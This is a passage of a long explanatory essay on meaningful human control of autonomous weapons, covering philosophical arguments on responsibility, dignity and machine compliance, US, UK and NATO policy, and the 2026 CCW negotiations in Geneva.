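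Before Wood's article, ICRAC had already objected to relying on limits set in advance, because it wanted commanders to be able to react to changes after they had planned an attack. Wood answers that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that a longer delay calls for more extensive precautions. But a bullet is in the air for a second or two, while an autonomous weapon might hunt for a day. If there is a 2 per cent chance in any given hour that a bulldozer will drive into the valley, the risk of meeting one rises to 38 per cent over a 24-hour hunt. Wood's argument therefore depends heavily on a short time limit, and he agrees that responsible use requires narrow limits on time and place.

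Those limits cannot exclude every important change. A tank crew can surrender anywhere and at any time, and radar and microphones may not detect that they have climbed out with their hands up. The commander's purpose can change too, for example when the convoy a company is protecting turns back.

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, accept that jamming, the speed of an attack or the number of machines sometimes makes real-time supervision impossible. They agree with Wood that people can then exercise control beforehand, but add that planners must allow for moral, ethical and legal contingencies. They also think forces will need to reassess during an operation whether the planned control still suits the situation, and expect this to be difficult.

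Unpredictable machines raise a different problem. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and compares the remaining unpredictability of AI to the scatter of grenade fragments. But test explosions can establish how far fragments fly, whereas a recognition program might pass a thousand tests and then mistake a tractor with a long pipe on its trailer for a tank, because no test included anything like it.

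Wood suggests combining several sensors. If radar and microphones each mistook 10 per cent of bulldozers for tanks, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. But a bulldozer may fool both because it is heavy, metallic and loud, and then the figure could stay close to 10 per cent. A camera would probably help more, because it can pick up differences in shape and markings that the others miss.

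A post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) casts doubt on whether people can exercise meaningful control over autonomous weapons at all. It cites people's cognitive limits when they work with computers, how algorithms reach decisions, and the speed at which machines act. Cognitive limits and machine speed count most heavily against last-second approval, so they partly support Wood's case for deciding earlier. The doubt about how algorithms reach decisions is more serious for him, because a commander cannot set sensible limits for a weapon whose mistakes she cannot anticipate.

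### From a phrase to a specification

Wood and ICRAC both use "meaningful human control" to describe what they want, but they want nearly opposite things. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude". People who used it disagreed about whether it added a new rule to the laws of war or described how to obey the existing ones. Other wording has not settled the matter. Boardman and McNeish list five adjectives and nine nouns used for the human role, which combine into 45 phrases such as "sufficient human judgment" and "appropriate human involvement". Diplomats in Geneva have negotiated over such wording for years.

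Some of the vagueness of "meaningful human control" is deliberate. Article 36 (2016) says that it always presented the phrase as a way to structure debate, and Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the concept together. That may suit diplomats who need a starting point, but an engineer designing the C-RAM operator's screen cannot work from a term that is still undefined.

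Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted their two conditions to serve as design requirements. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) found an ambiguity in the tracking condition that designers would first have to resolve. The system could respond to the reasons people actually have, or to the reasons they ought to have. Suppose a base commander does not care whether his gun's shells fall on a nearby village. A gun that ignores the village tracks his actual reasons perfectly. Veluwenkamp argues that the condition must mean the reasons people ought to have. This seems right, but engineers then need someone to tell them what those reasons are.

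NATO researchers have tried to write requirements that engineers can test. An exploratory team first described human control along six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- ability to change the system's behaviour, either in real time or in advance
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- ability to predict what the system will do and how its surroundings will affect it

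The NATO research group HFM-330 then used these dimensions to draft sample requirements. One is that a system "SHALL" give trained people sufficient time to understand the situation, decide and intervene. Boardman and McNeish explain that each project must replace words like "sufficient" with measurable criteria and design its own tests.

The time requirement is fairly easy to specify for the C-RAM. The operator has 11 seconds to notice an aircraft, understand the danger and stop the gun, and the army can use a simulator to measure how often operators manage it. If they succeeded in all of 300 realistic trials, the army could be about 95 per cent confident that they would fail in fewer than 1 in 100 similar cases. If they succeeded in all of 100 trials, the army could be equally confident only that they would fail in fewer than about 3 in 100.

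Freedom of choice is harder to measure. Software could meet a rule requiring at least ten options by offering 15 plans that all destroy a bridge full of refugees. The C-RAM's operator can only let the gun fire or stop it, but those two options are enough for most rockets.

Testers would have to repeat such tests whenever an army connects the gun to another system. For example, the gun might start to receive data from a neighbouring base's radar, which reports small drones as rockets. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control when the systems are connected, so the new tests would have to cover the gun and the radar together. Even then, the trials would only estimate how often operators fail to stop the gun in time. Whether one failure in a hundred is acceptable depends on how much risk to an airliner is justified to protect the base.

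## Does morality require human control?

Suppose engineers connect the C-RAM to airliners' transponders, and trials then show that it endangers fewer passengers when it runs alone than when an operator can overrule it. Some people would remove the operator. Others would say the army still owes the passengers a person in charge. The first group values human control only as a means of making armed forces behave better. The second group thinks morality requires human control in itself.

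Both groups can support the same rule as long as machines make mistakes that people would not. Good enough test results should eventually change the first group's minds. The second group needs a different kind of argument, because no test could change theirs. In ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a campaigner recalls proposing human control as a new principle, whether or not anyone could derive it from existing philosophy or law. The proposal relied on almost everyone's repugnance at machines deciding to kill. Repugnance is an uncertain guide. Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139, but armies kept using it, while horror at poison gas led to a lasting ban. Philosophers have tried to say exactly what would be wrong with letting machines decide.

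### Who answers for the killing?

Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the minotaur article, made the best-known attempt. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a drone that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its sensors worked and it registered the surrender, but it attacked anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have cost too much. A soldier who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead, and argues as follows:

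1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less its programmers and its commander control what it does.
3. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use weapons that choose for themselves to this degree.

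Sparrow starts from respect for the enemy. He writes that an army treats its enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't fully control but are too young to take the blame. Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, had named this lack of anyone to hold responsible the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

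Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached that point. He compared them to artillery, whose commanders are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He also doubted that human approval would always make a person responsible for an attack. A pilot who fires because software has labelled an aircraft hostile is relying on a decision that she did not make.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) replies that commanders control more than the argument implies. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region controls whether anyone there faces the risk of a wrongful attack, even if she does not control which truck it bombs, because there would be no risk if she kept the drone on the ground. Himmelreich imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse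 him for that reason.

A commander who controls a risk is answerable for it, meaning she must explain why she took it, but she is not always to blame for the outcome. In another of Himmelreich's examples, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander owes an explanation and perhaps an apology, but deserves blame only if the order was negligent or reckless.

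Himmelreich leaves open how much a commander must know about the risk. If a testing office assured her that the drone recognised white flags, and she had no reason to doubt it, the office may be more answerable than she is. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility in such cases.

This reply works well for weapons whose mistakes are a known risk, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow's own example. When a soldier shoots prisoners, a court can convict him of murder and his commander of failing to supervise him. If a drone shoots them, the court can convict only the commander. The prisoners' relatives may feel wronged because there is no murderer to punish. But if drones killed prisoners far less often than soldiers do, it would be strange to prefer soldiers because a court could punish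 them afterwards.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use machines as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgment. Even if a commander is morally responsible for what a drone does, her army still has to hold her to account. For that it needs records, inquiries and named officers more than it needs a person to approve every shot.

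### Dignity and respect

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues from human rights rather than from blame:

1. Everyone has a right to life and to due process, which others may override only in limited conditions.
2. A person has to consider whether those conditions apply, and an automated process cannot do this on anyone's behalf.
3. Nobody may therefore let a machine start using lethal force unless people have judged it legitimate "in each and every case".

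A court example shows the appeal of this argument. If a program convicted exactly the same defendants as juries do, many people would still think that a man sentenced to death without any person hearing his case had been wronged. Campaigners still make similar arguments. In Human Rights Watch (2026), the head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots warns that autonomous weapons could undermine human dignity. Human Rights Watch has also argued that machines cannot understand the value of a life and that their algorithms reduce people to data points.

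But soldiers get no hearing before the enemy shoots them. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider each person in it, and the laws of war do not require him to. The comparison with a court suits policing better, because a police officer must judge whether a particular person is a threat. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, was writing about law enforcement when he called force from unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Writing about armed conflict, Heyns (2017) noted that people would remain in the wider decision-making loop even if a computer chose the target.

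Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, looks for an argument that fits war, and builds it on an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel:

1. Even in war, people who attack others must relate to them as human beings, with an intention directed at them.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody decides whether that person should live or die.
3. Killing people in this way therefore fails to respect their humanity.

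Sparrow's argument treats the robot as the killer, and he raises the main objection himself. If the robot is a tool, the intention belongs to the officer who launched it, and she is in much the same position as someone who buries a mine or fires a missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who will die. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, call the supposed difference between these robots and accepted weapons "illusory". They add that if an army may send soldiers somewhere, and machines would kill fewer civilians there, sending the machines is consistent with respect.

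The comparison could also be a reason to reject the older weapons, since many people are uneasy about mines. But anyone who rejects autonomous weapons for this reason would also have to reject most long-range artillery, which few critics propose.

Sparrow therefore relies on convention instead. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime, even though it causes him no pain, because it expresses contempt, and whether an act expresses contempt depends partly on how people understand it. He argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. He admits that this case is weaker than critics might want, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty ban.

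A convention can support a ban only while people share it. Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to killer robots. However, Michael Horowitz reported in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect US troops. It is hard to imagine that protecting troops would also make them more willing to accept mutilating corpses. At least some of the hostility therefore seems to depend on what people expect the weapons to do, which is also what matters to those who value human control only for its results.

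### Killing for the right reasons

Jenkins and Purves rejected Sparrow's argument, but they had already made one of their own against autonomous weapons. With Bradley Strawser, they set it out in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015):

1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, such as to stop an aggressor.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it lacks the attitudes that this requires.
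3. There is therefore a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it chooses only lawful targets.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because it gives him a chance to kill people he hates. He shoots only enemy combatants and obeys every rule. His conduct is faultless, but most people would be disturbed to learn that he was there. They would also be disturbed by a sociopath who killed the same combatants without any sense that killing matters. The three argue that a machine is like the sociopath.

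Real armies, however, contain many soldiers with poor motives. Some conscripts fight to stay out of prison, and some volunteers fight for pay or to avenge a friend. If a bad motive made an otherwise lawful killing wrong, a commander would have to find out why each soldier fired. The three philosophers reply that an army cannot avoid recruiting a few sociopaths, but that choosing to send many of them would be different. This distinction is fair, but a machine is unlike the men in their examples. The racist is disturbing because he hates his victims and may break the rules once nobody is watching, whereas a machine has neither good motives nor hatred.

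Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, objects to both this argument and the responsibility gap. In his view, both rest on the incoherent claim that a machine makes real decisions but cannot be responsible for them. If the machine is a genuine agent, it can bear responsibility; otherwise, its "decisions" are those of the people who built and sent it, and those people had reasons.

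Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept that the objection applies to a smart landmine that spares children but not to an ordinary one that spares nobody, even though the smart mine would be better in that respect. Few people would want to choose between the two mines on the basis of reasons alone.

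### The case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks that human emotion is part of the problem. His argument, from Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, and a later essay, runs roughly as follows:

1. If two ways of fighting are equally effective, an army should choose the one that better protects civilians and others whom the law protects.
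2. Soldiers often break the law because of fear, anger, frustration or the wish for revenge.
3. Engineers may eventually build machines that break it less often.
4. If they do, armies should use those machines.

He quotes a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, published by the US Army Surgeon General's office in 2006. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

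A machine need not fear death, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster. He adds that they could avoid the fixation on first impressions that may have misled the crew of the USS Vincennes, and could report crimes by the soldiers around them.

Some of these advantages come from taking people off the battlefield, and people can still make the decisions remotely. A remote operator can hold fire until someone shoots at the robot, and can see through the same sensors an autonomous robot would use. Autonomy matters most to Arkin's argument when the operator would be angry, slow or out of contact.

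The same is true of the duty to spare soldiers needless risk, which Sparrow and Henschke used to defend the minotaur. Strawser's *Moral Predators* (2010) applies the duty to risks that do not help achieve a good goal, and only if other things are equal. The duty is a strong reason to send a drone instead of a patrol, but it is a reason to let the drone choose its targets only where remote control fails, for example because of jamming. It also does not hold if the drone would save two soldiers but kill three more civilians than the patrol, because other things are then not equal.

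Sparrow objects that Arkin uses the wrong standard. A soldier who unlawfully kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Since people can obey the law perfectly, Sparrow thinks it reasonable to demand that they do. He also rejects the reply that villagers might prefer the machines, because an army that offers them a choice between two dangers has not obtained their free consent to either.

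Sparrow's standard is right for judging a soldier on trial, but it is less helpful to a commander choosing whom to send. If she expects the soldiers to kill three civilians and the machines two, sending the soldiers means one more expected death, even though they could behave perfectly. She may also be able to send nobody, an option Arkin's comparison leaves out.

A second objection is that calm can make killing easier. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both the people they kill and the people who use them, that authorisation from above and routine make this worse, and that together these weaken moral restraint. Arkin himself repeats a claim from the Second World War that only 15 per cent of the American soldiers in one set of interviews had fired at the enemy in an engagement. Historians have questioned that figure. But if some soldiers do hold back from firing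 at lawful targets, machines that never held back could kill more people while obeying the law more strictly.

Atrocities can have causes other than a soldier's anger. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes ethnic cleansing, punishing a population and removing people who might fight later. A government can adopt these aims as policy and choose a machine's targets accordingly, even if such thinking is alien to AI, as Arkin says. A machine programmed by that government would probably carry out an order that a soldier might refuse.

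### What would show that machines comply better?

There is no good evidence yet that machines obey the laws of war better than people. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin describes his system as a prototype tested in simulation and a set of "baby-steps". He also supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they met international standards. The Surgeon General's survey shows that soldiers behave badly, but it did not test any machines. It also doesn't provide a baseline for unlawful killing, because its questions were about blows and damaged property and it did not count engagements.

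Sparrow accepts that machines might distinguish targets well in places with few civilians, such as under the sea, in air combat, or in a marked-off area where tanks are fighting. He expects them to struggle in cities, where identifying a target often depends on context. For example, men in some countries carry rifles as a matter of honour, and a retired tank may stand in a playground. Even away from cities, a machine would have to recognise that a crew has surrendered, or that a ship is too badly damaged to fight.

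A proper comparison would put people and machines in the same situations, and the judges would not know which had made each decision. Nobody appears to have published one. It would also need many trials. If soldiers wrongly open fire in one engagement in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 faultless trials to show with similar confidence that a machine did better, ten times as many as in the C-RAM example. The enemy would also keep adapting to the software after the trials ended.

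### If the machine obeyed the law better

Suppose a machine passed all those trials. Some of the arguments would still require human control, but not over the same thing:

| Argument | Must a person approve each killing? | Must people choose what the war is for? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap, after Himmelreich's reply | No, if someone answers for the launch | Yes, if relatives are owed a reason |
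| Asaro's due process | Yes | Not by itself |
| Sparrow's respect | Yes, if the robot is the killer or convention condemns its use | Not by itself |
| Right reasons | No, if the machine prevents enough wrongful deaths | Yes |
| Arkin's better compliance | No | It does not say |
| Duty to protect soldiers | No | It needs a good goal, but does not say who sets it |

Better compliance with the laws of war is relevant mainly to whether machines should choose targets. These laws apply to both sides in the same way, whoever started the fighting, so a machine could follow them perfectly in a war of conquest, and its compliance would be no evidence that it should decide whether to fight.

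The responsibility argument is stronger when applied to aims. Relatives want to know why someone died, and a commander who launched an autonomous weapon can tell them, for instance that it was sent to destroy a gun that was shelling a town. If a machine had also chosen the aims of the war, then on Himmelreich's account she would still be answerable for handing over that choice, but she could tell them only that she had trusted the machine.

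The argument from right reasons is also stronger there. Just war theorists have long held that whoever starts a war must intend to achieve a just purpose. If machines hold a pass so that refugees can escape, the government that sent them can have that intention. But if no person chose the purpose, the intention is missing from the entire war.

Ryseff wants people to choose the objectives, and can accept machines that do much of the fighting. An army could satisfy the duty Asaro describes while letting a machine choose the aims of the war, as long as people judged every use of lethal force. According to *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, arguments like Asaro's support particularly restrictive readings of meaningful human control. They also leave little room for control through limits set beforehand. Someone who defends Ryseff's conclusion by appealing to dignity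 is therefore defending a different kind of human control from the one he wants.

The two levels overlap, because the law itself requires a judgment about what an attack is worth. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose bombing a fuel depot would kill four people who live beside it. The bombing may be lawful if the depot supplies an enemy offensive that begins tomorrow, but unlawful if a ceasefire begins tomorrow. Software might predict the deaths and the delay to the offensive better than any staff officer. But people would have to decide how many deaths a day's delay can justify before any test could show that a machine applied this rule more reliably than soldiers do.

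## What have states agreed to require?

Officers follow national policy and treaties regardless of what philosophers conclude. Several governments require people to exercise judgment over the use of force, but the American, British and NATO rules do not require a person to approve every attack.

### National rules

The United States has the most detailed public rules, set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but Sari (2026), a legal study from that summer, still cites the 2023 version.

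The directive requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must check that each weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or get instructions from its operator. Anyone who uses the weapon must obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this when the need is urgent.

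American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that some news reports have wrongly claimed it does. How much human judgment is "appropriate" depends on the circumstances. A gun that shoots down rockets and a drone that hunts individual soldiers presumably need different amounts, but the directive gives no scale for measuring them.

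Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and the next year's act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. One bill introduced in Congress would define an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select or engage targets without further intervention, while the Pentagon's definition covers only weapons that both select and engage them. Read literally, the bill would also cover a missile that finds its own targets but waits for a person's permission to strike them.

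The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may find and rank targets for an operator to choose from, but it might not cover a headquarters program like Maven. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, do apply to such software. They call for staff to use appropriate judgment and care, but don't require the detailed reviews that the directive does.

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon as it works or by setting its limits beforehand, so the policy could allow the irretrievable weapons that Wood defends. A broader directive, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in 2024, covers AI throughout the ministry, including decision-support software. It requires each major branch to appoint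 a senior officer to answer for its AI.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI. The principles require that a person be clearly responsible for each use of AI, and that people be able to notice unintended behavior and switch the system off. They cover targeting software as well as weapons, but they are political commitments, and each member decides how to carry them out. American, British and Belgian headquarters could all use a program that proposes a thousand targets a day, and none of these rules sets a minimum time for reviewing each target.

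### Nuclear weapons and the REAIM summits

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their statement has no means of verification and is narrower than the 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

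The word "informing" could matter a great deal. Suppose a president receives a computer-generated warning that 200 missiles are on their way and she has ten minutes to respond. If she orders a counterattack because she believes the warning, a human has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires. Under the wider commitment, people would also have to control the assessment of the warning.

Talks between the United States and China may have moved on to other weapons. The US delegation in Geneva said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage.

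A larger group of states has met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Their declarations cover military AI in general, including decision-support systems. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, Reuters reported. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

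The signatories affirmed that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons and endorsed clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training, but they took on no legal obligations. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted. Hill and Gerras's argument from speed relies on the same fear of unrestricted adversaries.

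### One objection is enough

The main attempt to write rules for all the leading military powers has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

The states decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. On the opening day of the November 2026 Review Conference, which is held every five years, Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but Russia could still block the agenda, and the meeting adjourned, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The previous conference, in 2021, had also failed to agree on binding rules, which Russia, the United States and others opposed. It sent the subject back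 to a group of experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

Even so, many states want to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa, which favours a treaty, warned in September 2026 against moving them elsewhere, because the CCW brings together states with very different military technology and security interests. A group of willing states could agree on stricter rules without Russia, but the rules would not bind Russia, and the signatories might later withdraw. Le Poidevin (2026) notes in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that several European countries have recently left the treaty banning landmines, which states negotiated outside the CCW, because they feel threatened by Russia.

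Most proposals in Geneva would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, for example, proposes banning those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. An autonomous drone that targets soldiers would be illegal, while an autonomous gun that fires only at incoming rockets would be legal within limits.

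ICRC (2026) adds that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military "by nature". A tank meets this test, whereas a civilian lorry becomes a lawful target only while it is used for a military purpose, such as carrying shells. A weapon that recognises the lorry may strike it after the driver has unloaded the shells and picked up his family. The restriction reduces this danger but does not remove it, because a tank's status can also change if its crew surrenders.

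China has supported new rules but defined the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, an engineer could probably exempt it by adding an off switch.

### How "meaningful" became "context-appropriate"

The Geneva drafts did not keep the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". A November 2024 version treated human control and judgement as essential to the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Later drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

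Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records a question from the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He asked whether, by using the term "context-appropriate", states accepted that people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target. Requiring "meaningful" control invites an argument over how much control is always enough. "Context-appropriate" allows the required control to differ between closed airspace over a desert and a crowded street, so governments that disagree about the street can still accept the term.

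Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that a revision the chair circulated in December 2025 moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing law to its section on measures specific to autonomous weapons. Several delegations had argued that the laws of war do not address human control over weapons. The placement matters because existing law already binds states, whereas a new measure would bind only those that accept it.

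The United States went further in March, when it refused to accept the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). Many delegations objected. An officer could think honestly and carefully about an attack and still launch a weapon that ignores every limit she has set, so her good faith would not protect the people it struck.

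In the last week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair reversed the order of the words and proposed "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment, so the control could come partly from engineering, such as a transponder link that stops a base's gun from firing at an airliner. Britain supported the change for a similar reason, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that the essential thing is for people to make the legal judgments.

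Israel had a different reason. Its delegate feared that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept would lead people to think someone had to supervise the weapon continuously. Israel wanted to count judgment that people exercise through the weapon's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but said they could accept the new one, on the understanding that people would still exercise control or decide how much of it the law required.

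The main disagreement emerged over Ireland's proposal to require that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy. The objection is sound for missile defence, as the example of the rocket-defence gun suggests, but much weaker for a weapon that circles over farmland all night.

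The ICRC took a middle position. It told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not always require them to control the weapon directly. On this view, limits set in advance can be enough if they keep the effects within what the commander has foreseen and accepted.

### What a commander would have to do

The experts reached agreement in the early hours of 5 September. The official date is 4 September, and the chair had proposed stopping the clock so they could finish. He presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* gives an automatic transcript of his summary and the reactions.

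Suppose a commander wants to attack enemy tanks under the agreed elements. She would first need to know whether her weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. On the last day, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that this depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, which the people behind the attack have determined themselves, from a class of targets within which the machine chooses. His explanation suggests the following results:

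| System | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Munitions that can attack only the eight tanks she has identified, and divide them among themselves | Apparently not, because she determined the group |
| Munitions that search a valley and attack any tank they find | Yes |
| A rocket-defence gun with an automatic mode, used with an operator who approves each shot | Apparently yes, because it can fire without her |
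| A program that lists 20 tanks, for an officer to approve and a pilot to bomb | Apparently not, because people act between the list and the bombs |

The gun's result partly closes a loophole, since switching on a requirement for human approval would not exempt software built into a weapon from the rules. The program in the last row remains outside them, although its list may determine who dies as much as any weapon's sensors do. Lavender would probably fall outside them too, whichever side's account of it is correct.

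If she chooses the munitions that search the valley, she must exercise control and judgment to ensure that the attack complies with the law. She could do this before launch, because people can exercise control and judgment indirectly as well as directly, according to Italy's delegate. She could check that civilians are unlikely to be in the valley, then restrict the munitions to tanks, to that area and to the hours before dawn. She would need to understand how the munitions are likely to behave in those conditions. The elements also include measures to keep people responsible and accountable. The chair's summary does not require her to approve each tank as a target or to be able to call the munitions back.

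It is less clear how tight her limits must be. During the final week, the ICRC argued that every user of such weapons needed, at a minimum, limits on targets, area and duration. Canada did not regard the listed measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Italy said afterwards that the agreed text contained concrete measures for putting human judgment and control into practice, but Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to do so.

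France listed several questions that the experts had left unresolved. One was how far a system may alter the parameters of its own mission. If the munitions could extend their search on their own into the next valley, where people live, the commander's check of the first valley would not protect those people. Another question was whether lawyers must review a weapon again after its makers modify it, which may happen often with software.

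Human Rights Watch (2026) blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text. It reports that the final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair's summary still includes a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. But without the deleted words, an army has less guidance on how to show that its officers understand these.

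For now, the commander has no new legal duty to do any of this. The experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty or a set of guidelines. Turkey put on record that the word "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has, and said the work should not become a step towards a binding agreement.

### The bargain of November 2026

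The Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with these elements. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to start negotiating rules. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle in their last week. It also warned that letting each country interpret the law for itself would weaken the law.

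The number of supporting states depends on the question. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations, but such a resolution cannot bind the Assembly's members. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against. By September, 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations in Geneva. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its members, which would have been enough under majority voting.

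Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing humanitarian law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing case for new limits. He also said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, much as Arkin hopes. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. A state could then call almost any arrangement human control, including launching a munition that selects its own targets once jamming has cut its radio link.

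The United States also considers existing law sufficient, Le Poidevin reports, but it was more willing to work on the details. Its delegate praised the agreed paragraphs on control and human judgment, and asked for several more years, with expert subgroups, to clarify how the law applies to these weapons and how to help states obey it. States could also exchange information about their practice, since the technology is changing quickly. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the United States proposed non-binding guidelines and five years to draft them. Antena 3 reports that diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise.

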